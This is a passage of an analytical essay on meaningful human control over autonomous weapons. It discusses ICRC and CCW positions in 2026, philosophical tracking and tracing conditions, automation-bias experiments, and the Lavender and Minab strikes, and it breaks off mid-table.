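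The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) comes close to the best case for control set in advance. According to the paper, a commander must judge the lawfulness of every strike an autonomous weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The commander must do this before activating the weapon, because it then selects targets without human intervention. The ICRC thinks commanders can make this judgment only under strict limits, which keep the number of possible outcomes small.

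This explains its concern with the type of target. A warship or a tank is a military objective "by nature", and will almost certainly still be one when the weapon strikes. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, which can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. If a commander listed the bus as a target in the morning, it could have stopped being a military objective by the afternoon. People's status can change even faster, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded in seconds.

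Horowitz's missile and bomber hunter might pass the ICRC's test on targets, because military aircraft are military objectives by nature. A tank that fired on infantry would fail it. But the ICRC also wants supervision and timely deactivation, and in 2026 it allowed for self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. Horowitz accepts a missile that nobody can override, whereas the ICRC would probably want it at least to disable itself if it found no valid target.

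Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep the UN text's limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Campaigners and the Pentagon can both accept that an authorisation needs a time limit and still disagree about whether it may last a week and who should have the power to decide.

States have not settled these questions. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Austria complained about late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said that states should choose their own forms of human control. Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another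 United Nations transcript. The review conference in November failed to start treaty negotiations. It agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### A mission authorisation

The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* describes autonomy as a way for commanders to delegate control to a machine while keeping command. One of its sample orders, meant for intense fighting where no civilians are present, is to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. As written, the order limits little except the location. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a more formal "advance control directive" and stresses that people need to learn how a weapon behaves through exercises and trials before they rely on it.

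In an invented example of a fuller order, a brigade has to cross a river within range of enemy rocket launchers, and it expects jamming. Its commander authorises three attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike.

| Part of the order | What the commander authorises | What it leaves to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop rocket fire on the river crossing | Nothing |
| Target type | Tracked rocket launchers of one named model; no other vehicles and no people on foot | Deciding whether an object is that model |
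| Area | A marked rectangle, 5 km by 3 km, excluding the village and 500 m around it | Where to search, and which launcher to attack first |
| Duration | 05:10 to 05:40 today | When to strike within the half hour |
| Number of engagements | One per drone, so three at most | Whether to use all three |
| Before launch | Reconnaissance from the past 30 minutes shows no civilians in the area; a legal adviser has reviewed the order | Nothing |
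| Abort conditions | Break off if a person on foot or any vehicle of another type is within 100 m of the target, if identification is below the tested threshold, or if the drone is unsure of its position | Detecting each of these |
| Communications | The operator can recall the drones; if the link fails, they continue within these limits | Carrying on alone |
| Changes | Only the commander may change the target type, area or times | Choosing a route |
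| Testing | Use only the software version that passed tests on this model, in similar terrain and weather, and against decoys | Nothing |
| End of mission | At 05:40, any remaining drone flies to a marked empty field and disables itself | Carrying out the shutdown |
| Review | Another aircraft photographs each impact; no further launches until officers have checked the results | Nothing |
| Authority | The brigade commander signs by name | Nothing |

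The order leaves the machine to identify the launcher and detect anyone nearby. Both are questions of fact, and testers can measure how often the software gets them wrong. The commander decided in advance how much harm to civilians the attack could justify, and set the 100-metre rule accordingly.

That rule is crude. It would stop a drone from attacking a launcher with one enemy soldier beside it, even if the launcher was about to fire on hundreds of soldiers. It would also allow an attack near a farmhouse if reconnaissance had missed a family hiding in the cellar. A person studying the scene might do better in the first case, but probably not in the second.

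Surrender is a harder problem. If the launcher's crew climb out with their hands up, the drone should break off, because there are people on foot beside the target. If they stay inside and try to surrender by radio, the order doesn't cover this, and jamming may prevent an officer who hears them from recalling the drone.

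## The case for judging control by its quality

The commander of the river crossing never watches the drones strike, but may control them better than an officer who approves each strike from one cropped photograph. If so, a person's position in the loop is little guide to their control unless we also consider what they know and can do. People who take this view usually call their standard meaningful human control. The phrase began with campaigners. Philosophers have since developed a theory of it, and diplomats have discussed it for years.

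### A phrase in search of conditions

Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control the government meant. In a 2014 briefing paper, which DiNapoli quotes, Article 36 argued that someone who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on", knowing nothing else, would not have meaningful control.

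That excludes the worst case but doesn't define what would be good enough. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered three components in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes published a different list in 2016.

| Question | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes |
|---|---|---|
| What must people do? | Make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon | Judge and act in time |
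| What must they know? | Enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful | Accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context |
| What must the weapon be like? | Designed and tested for effective control, with properly trained operators | Predictable, reliable and transparent |
| Must someone be able to intervene? | Not required | Yes, there must be a potential for timely intervention |
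| Must someone answer for the result? | Not listed separately | Yes, to a certain standard |

The lists largely match on knowledge and testing, and neither requires a person to be at a particular point in the loop, but they differ on intervention. DiNapoli compares them with lists from the Red Cross and Sharkey's robot arms control committee, and finds that only Horowitz and Scharre leave out the power to intervene. Under their version, control over a missile can therefore be meaningful even if nobody can call it back. Their version also fits American practice, which both men knew firsthand. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

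It is hard to settle this disagreement by comparing lists, because a list of ingredients doesn't explain why control needs them.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to explain the concept in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done anything else. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. The learner could not have made the car go left, because the instructor would have forced it to the right. But the learner still guided the car, since the instructor never touched the wheel.

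Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. It requires the process that leads to the action to respond to reasons, so that a good reason to act differently could make a difference. The process must also be the person's own, which means the person has taken responsibility for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for systems made up of people, machines and organisations. They consider both necessary.

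The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. One way to test this is to change an important fact and ask whether the outcome would change too. For example, a weapon that would fire on a tank coming down the road should hold its fire if an ambulance came instead. This would count as tracking whether a supervisor pressed a button, the software recognised the ambulance, or a commander had kept the weapon away from that road.

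The second is tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition isn't met if engineers understand the machine and officers take responsibility for it, but no single person does both.

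A system can meet either condition without the other. A drone would meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition if it held fire in all the right situations because its training happened to go well, but nobody knew why or could say when it would stop doing so. The reverse would be true if a commander knew that a drone couldn't tell soldiers from farmers, accepted the blame in advance and launched it anyway.

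The theory explains why intervention is left off the list. Like the learner driver, a commander can guide an outcome without being able to change it at the last moment. Intervention is one way to make the machine respond to human reasons, and sometimes the only way that works, but it isn't part of the definition of control.

Deciding whose reasons count is harder. A weapon could respond very precisely to the wishes of a commander who wanted a massacre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would exclude this by requiring the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons, but people at war often disagree about which those are. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) arranged reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's intention to overtake up to society's interest in safe roads. This makes it easier to say whose reasons a system follows, but somebody still has to decide whose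 should prevail.

### Four properties that engineers can look for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to put in a specification. In *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from them, using automated vehicles and hiring software as examples. For a drone, these properties are roughly as follows.

1. People have written down the conditions in which it is morally acceptable to use the drone, and the drone stays within them. Car makers already define where a self-driving car can operate safely, such as on dry motorways. This property adds a moral boundary to the technical one, so that a drone able to fly over a hospital may still be barred from doing so.
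2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. An operator who believes that the drone will ask before firing, when it won't, lacks this.
3. The people who carry responsibility have enough ability and authority to act on it. A lieutenant who must answer for a strike needs the power to refuse it.
4. It is possible to connect what the machine does to the actions of particular people who know that they are morally responsible.

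The first two mainly help with tracking, the fourth with tracing, and the third with both. An inspector could look for all four before the drone launches by reading the written limits, questioning the operators and checking who may cancel a strike.

### A loitering weapon over a town

Suppose an army is hunting a truck-mounted radar that has driven into a town. It sends a loitering weapon, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The radar is worth destroying because it guides missiles against the army's helicopters. But the army should not strike if doing so would kill many civilians, and it has no reason to strike if the truck it finds isn't carrying the radar.

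In the first case, a person is in the loop. The drone sends an operator a close-up of a vehicle, labelled as the radar with 94% confidence. The operator has 15 seconds to decide and no other picture. The close-up doesn't show a queue at a bus stop across the road, so the operator would see the same image and press the same button whether the street was crowded or empty. Tracking fails because the strike doesn't respond to the most important reason against it, the danger to the people in the queue.

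Tracing can also fail. The engineers know that their software sometimes mistakes a fire engine for this radar, but they think the army uses the drone only in open country. The operator has never heard of the problem, and the commander assumes the operator is checking. Each has part of the understanding or part of the responsibility, but nobody has enough of both. A wider picture, more time and proper training could fix these problems without changing the operator's place in the loop.

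With a person on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while a supervisor watches live video of the whole street and can call off the dive until the last few seconds. If a bus pulls up before then, the supervisor can stop the attack, so the system responds to bystanders the camera shows, but not to a family behind a wall. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends partly on what the supervisor thinks the job is. If the supervisor's orders are to watch for technical faults, the supervisor and the commander may each assume that the other is watching for bystanders.

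In the final case, a person is over the loop and the radio is off. Reconnaissance within the past hour has confirmed that the residents have left. The commander restricts the drone to a goods yard on the edge of town, for 20 minutes, against that one model of radar, and sets it to break off if it detects a person nearby. If the radar leaves, the mission ends when the 20 minutes are up. Testers have tested the software on fire engines and fixed the error they found. The commander has trained with the weapon, knows how it fails and has signed the order. The system can meet both conditions even though nobody is watching.

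It passes largely because the town is empty. If the residents were home and the limits were the same, many of the people at risk would be indoors, where the drone's sensors couldn't detect them, and tracking would fail again. The example supports the claim that the human's position doesn't determine whether control is meaningful, but it also suggests that an over-the-loop commander needs much more favourable surroundings than a well-equipped operator who can look at the street.

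### Letting the requirement vary

Amoroso and Tamburrini build this dependence on circumstances into their proposed rules. They want human control to stop a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, leave somebody accountable, and make sure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. The amount of control this requires depends on the weapon and its setting, so a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less than a drone that loiters above houses.

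The proposal sets a default for all armies instead of letting each decide how much control a weapon needs. A person would have to select the target, as at the top two levels of the scale for weapons. States could agree on exceptions, such as supervision with a veto for purely defensive weapons that attack only objects. Attacks on goals fixed in advance would generally be unacceptable, unless the limits on space and time were so tight that people had in effect made the targeting decisions themselves.

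The goods yard might just qualify for an exception, but the inhabited town would not. Starting from a strict default also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, unlike the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" standard. But states would have to negotiate the exceptions, and probably renegotiate them as sensors and software improve.

### The argument for dropping the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the loop has outlived its usefulness and that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by it. DiNapoli makes the familiar objection that a person can be in or on the loop depending on where one draws it. The more important objection is that the loop sets no minimum standard for the quality of human control, so a person counts as in it whether "awake or asleep at the switch".

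DiNapoli uses a list from *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, to show how little the phrase "in the loop" commits anyone to. The paper lists nine roles that a human can play in an automated decision. The human may correct errors, act as a backup, supply reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take the blame, stand in for human values, slow things down, keep a job, or connect the machine to its users. The phrase covers all nine, so someone whose only role is to keep a job is as much in the loop as someone who catches mistakes.

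Asking only whether a human is in the loop also draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from those who built the system. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Sailors were steering, so humans were in the loop. The Navy's first investigation blamed them, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had shifted by accident from one station to another, which confused the crew in the minutes before the crash.

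DiNapoli proposes instead that control is generally meaningful if a human keeps the ability "to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. The understanding needed also depends on the role. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's laws, but an army should issue a mortar only if its designers understand how it works.

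This standard would also cover software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. At a US Army demonstration in 2020, one program combined data from many sources, a second found threats in the data and produced coordinates, and a third matched the targets with weapons. The directive didn't cover these programs because none of them was a weapon, no matter how much they influenced what a human later approved.

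The weak point of this standard is that it lets strong control in one role make up for weak control in another. DiNapoli argues that C-RAM, the gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, can be under meaningful control even in fully automatic mode, because it applies the judgement of the engineers who programmed it. That is plausible for rockets, which look much the same every year. But every weapon has engineers, so if enough testing can make up for having nobody present, the standard could exclude as few weapons as the widest definition of the loop, which counts a human involved at any stage. DiNapoli acknowledges that the Red Cross has doubted whether control during development and deployment can compensate for little or none during operation. The requirement to understand the system does rule out some weapons, but the definition sets no minimum for how much a commander must understand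 before sending a weapon over a town.

DiNapoli also reintroduces the loop, since he says operators and supervisors roughly correspond to the old humans in and on the loop. The case against using the loop as a standard is strong, but it still has some use as a description because a commander needs to know whether anyone will be able to stop the drone.

### Does it demand too much supervision?

The United States has repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control because, as Horowitz explained, it thinks the phrase implies constant supervision. If it does, the standard would rule out guided missiles that hardly anybody objects to.

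The complaint is justified for Roff and Moyes's list, read strictly, and for the Red Cross's 2017 list, which included human supervision. It does not apply to Horowitz and Scharre's list or to the tracking and tracing conditions. An AMRAAM pilot can satisfy all of these without being able to recall the missile, if the pilot has identified a hostile aircraft, knows how the missile might go astray and has checked for other aircraft nearby.

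DiNapoli thinks American officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, and points to a 2018 US working paper that repeatedly treats it as manual control. He adds that requiring human intervention conflicts with the way many countries use automated defences. Crews can usually switch those defences off, however, so guided missiles are a better example.

### Can anyone check it?

Other critics say the phrase is too imprecise to be a legal standard. An inspector can see whether a control panel has a stop button, but not whether an officer understood the situation.

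DiNapoli replies that good legal standards are often vague. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. The laws of war require "all feasible precautions" and forbid "superfluous injury" without defining either precisely, and states clarify the meaning over time through their practice.

The comparison has limits. Courts made the reasonable person a usable standard by applying it to thousands of disputes, with evidence that both sides could examine. Hardly any court will see the test data for a secret drone, and armies rarely publish the reasoning behind a strike, so outsiders will seldom know enough about military practice for it to clarify a standard of human control.

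But an army could do much of the checking itself. To test tracking, it could put a bus beside the target in an exercise and see whether the strike still goes ahead. To test tracing, it could ask the officer who signs the order to explain when the weapon is likely to fail and who will answer for it. These tests would be imperfect, but much more informative than checking whether someone has a button to press. It would be harder to get armies to show outsiders the results. That would be just as hard with a precise standard, and the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no easier to verify.

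### What states have agreed

Diplomats have been arguing about these questions under the UN convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law, and avoided the word "meaningful". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most supporters of a treaty want, and "context-appropriate" allows requirements to vary.

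The draft text of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) mostly judged control by its quality. Under the draft, a human should assess the legal obligations, and those responsible should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. States should train operators, give them interfaces they can understand and reduce automation bias. The draft didn't require a person in or on the loop. It allowed for either timely deactivation or a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, so a weapon that nobody supervised might comply. The measures were worded as things states "should" do, and agreement on them was provisional.

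Many states were ready to turn an earlier version into law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), delegations were still debating what the control phrase meant in September 2025 when Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 countries, which called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin. A year later, more than 70 states supported using the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

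The wording changed again, to "control and human judgment", before the expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns, since "control" alone might include control by software. Greece preferred the earlier wording too, but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

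States also disagreed about whether the phrase adds anything to existing law. The chair had earlier moved it from the part of the draft that restated the laws of war to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. But just before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, a United Nations transcript shows. If other states read the text the same way, it requires only the control that the laws of war already require, and states have disagreed throughout about what that control is.

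At the same meeting, the chair recorded a more definite understanding that draws the line in much the same place as the Pentagon's glossary. A "specific group of targets" means a group picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, so a swarm that hunted the scattered tanks by model alone would still count as autonomous.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Before the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

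Under the consensus rule, one refusal was enough to stop them. At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference gave itself until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might also be viewed less favourably.

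Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Without the convention's consensus rule, they could adopt a stricter standard of control, perhaps one that specifies what a commander must know before launching a weapon. It would bind only the countries that joined, which would probably not include Russia or the United States.

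## What happens to human review when decisions multiply

A rule about what a commander must know before an attack works only if the commander has time to find it out. An officer who approves three strikes a day can study each one. When software proposes hundreds of targets a day, it is much less clear that the officer is still exercising any judgement in approving them. The case for human approval depends on the officer being able to tell good proposals from bad ones.

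### How much time there is for each decision

The time available for each decision depends on three quantities:

time per decision = reviewers × working time ÷ decisions

The US and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One reviewer working without rest would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten such reviewers sharing the targets would have had about 14 minutes for each, or about 7 minutes if each reviewer worked a twelve-hour shift. If two people had to check every target, the time would halve again.

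On a real day, reviewers would also have less time than these averages when many targets came up at once. If half the targets came up within two hours, ten reviewers, all on duty, would each have less than two and a half minutes per target.

But the formula also shows that a shortage of time is partly a choice. Ten people could review 1,000 targets for an hour each in ten ten-hour days before a war starts. Planners probably picked many of the first day's targets well in advance, so the 86 seconds is the pace of the strikes and not necessarily the time anyone spent on a target. Reviewers have less time for targets that appear during the fighting.

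The time reviewers have affects how many mistakes they catch. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions, 1% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Two wrong actions get through. If the number of proposals rises to 10,000 and reviewers still catch 80%, 20 get through. But if the higher volume makes reviewers careless and they catch only 20%, 80 get through, so ten times as many decisions lead to forty times as many uncaught mistakes.

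An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the US military's Maven software correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are too old to describe today's software, and recognising an object differs from proposing a target, but they are a reason not to assume that reviewers will have few mistakes to find.

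Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The rule would prevent the fastest approvals but do little to limit their number, since one person taking five seconds for each could still approve 1,000 attacks in 83 minutes.

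### What experiments show about checking a machine

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students in a simplified flight simulation had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch some gauges and a map, and press the right button when certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always accurate.

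Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although their gauges or map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much faith in the computer doesn't seem to explain their errors. Warning reviewers that a machine makes mistakes isn't enough, because these students knew the aid could be wrong and followed it anyway. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors.

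The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. That is a good reason to give people such aids but little reason to rely on people to check them, because a person can do better with a machine than alone even while catching few of its mistakes.

Professionals make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong advice from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

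More recent AI doesn't seem to have removed the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and in medicine, so it is better evidence that people tend to follow wrong advice than of how strong that tendency would be in a targeting cell.

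Adding reviewers helps less than the formula suggests. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. The pairs were no better than single students at noticing what the aid had missed or rejecting its wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had sums to do, as a real colleague might have other work. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help either. Teaching students about automation bias did help. It cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still more than 40%.

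Making somebody responsible for a decision may also do less than supporters hope. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. If an army puts an officer's name on an approval, the officer still may not feel responsible for it.

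### People can also trust a machine too little

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting good advice. Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. They gave an answer, usually saw a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

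People changed their answer 23% of the time after seeing a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are slightly averse to algorithms, that a little knowledge makes people rely on them too much, and that greater knowledge corrects this.

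The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because advice can correct people who are wrong. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than guessing. People with that accuracy have good reason to listen to a well-tested aid, so for some of them, sticking with their first answer may have been the bigger error. The study is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how many bad targets a trained officer would approve.

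Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether answering first protects people from automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that tested this and other ways of making people think first. These methods reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing only its suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

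An army could use this result by having officers assess the raw evidence about a site before the software shows its label. But that takes longer than confirming a label, and a commander would drop it first when the queue grew. Annett and Giordano expect a faster tempo to leave less time for reflection, and they expect people to question a system less as it proves quick and consistent.

### When a requirement for review makes things worse

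In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green disputed the idea that weak review is better than none. Green surveyed 41 policies on software that governments use to make or inform decisions, and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty software seem legitimate, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software, and the reviewer takes the blame when it goes wrong.

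A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an army with no reviewers would accept software only if it got at most 0.5% of its proposals wrong, or 50 in 10,000. Because the army has reviewers and assumes they will catch 80% of mistakes, it accepts software that gets 1% wrong and expects 20 of the 100 mistakes to get through. If the reviewers actually catch 20%, 80 get through, which is 30 more than the army would have allowed with no reviewers and the stricter standard.

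The argument depends on the army lowering its standards because reviewers are there. If it would have bought the same software anyway, even reviewers who catch 20% prevent some deaths. Green would also require an agency to justify using the software at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, rather than simply drop human oversight. The public could then review the case. Public review is hard when weapons are secret, but an army could still require the evidence internally.

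### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most cited example of hurried review in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he wrote that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly, and that officers sometimes spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

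According to a summary in The Cove, a professional site for the Australian army, the Israeli army replied by acknowledging that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that its systems help human analysts and don't replace them, and that the published figures were "baseless in fact". Both sides therefore agree that the software exists, but they dispute the length of the checks, the error rate and the number of people marked.

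The Cove argues that the structural problem is the same whether officers took 20 seconds or 200, because an army that uses AI recommendations on this scale needs a set procedure for human authority. Such a procedure is necessary, but the time matters too. In 200 seconds an officer might compare a name with a second source, while a 20-second check that the target is a man can't show whether the software wrongly identified him as a fighter.

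If the disputed figures are right, a staff shortage doesn't fully explain the short checks. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the same list would take about 18 people working for a year. That is a lot of skilled work, and intelligence about where somebody is goes out of date in less than a year, but a large army could find the people if it thought the checks mattered enough.

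### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military used software called Maven against Iran. Besides recognising objects, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture, according to a Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to do it. By the end of the first month of the war, O'Connor reports, 13,000 targets had been struck.

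On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while Livingstone (2026) reports at least 168 in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Livingstone.

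Most accounts agree that American forces were responsible and that the intelligence was years out of date. They disagree about how much the software contributed:

- Officials told the New York Times early on that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed it on.
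- An analyst had made a note about the site, but planners missed it because the military's systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report covered in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Software had warned that the intelligence needed checking again, and senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", sources told CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
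- The Pentagon's unreleased review reportedly blames old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. That comes from International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), whose headline puts more of the blame on AI than its summary does.
- Maven recommended the school as a target, Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

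Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon hasn't published an account that would confirm it.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

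The Minab strike is limited evidence that human review gets worse as decisions multiply. If the reports are right, the school was mislabeled long before the war, and an officer with a whole afternoon to review the strike could still have approved it if all the evidence came from the same old file. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point. Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who didn't compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

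Volume may have mattered earlier in the process. Rechecking old entries on a list of thousands requires analysts, and the word "expediency" suggests that officials thought it would take too long. The Pentagon had also made such checks harder. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Lawfare puts more weight on the loss of these practices than on AI. If CNN's sources are right, the case also complicates the usual worry about automation bias, because people overrode a correct computer warning.

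According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check could keep up with thousands of targets and let people spend their limited time on the doubtful ones. It would miss a mistake if the public map contained the same one.

One terrible strike among thousands doesn't show that Maven makes targeting worse, but its defenders lack good evidence that it makes targeting better. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after its introduction doesn't prove that Maven caused it, since wars differ in intensity and in the orders commanders give.

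### How to find out whether approval adds anything

Knowing that a person approves every strike, as armies often say when AI targeting is questioned, tells us little about human review. So does knowing that people approve almost everything, as critics often reply. Four invented cases with 10,000 proposals each illustrate this. In the first three, reviewers never reject a correct proposal.

| Case | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals caught | Approval rate | Wrong proposals approved |
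|---|---|---|---|---|
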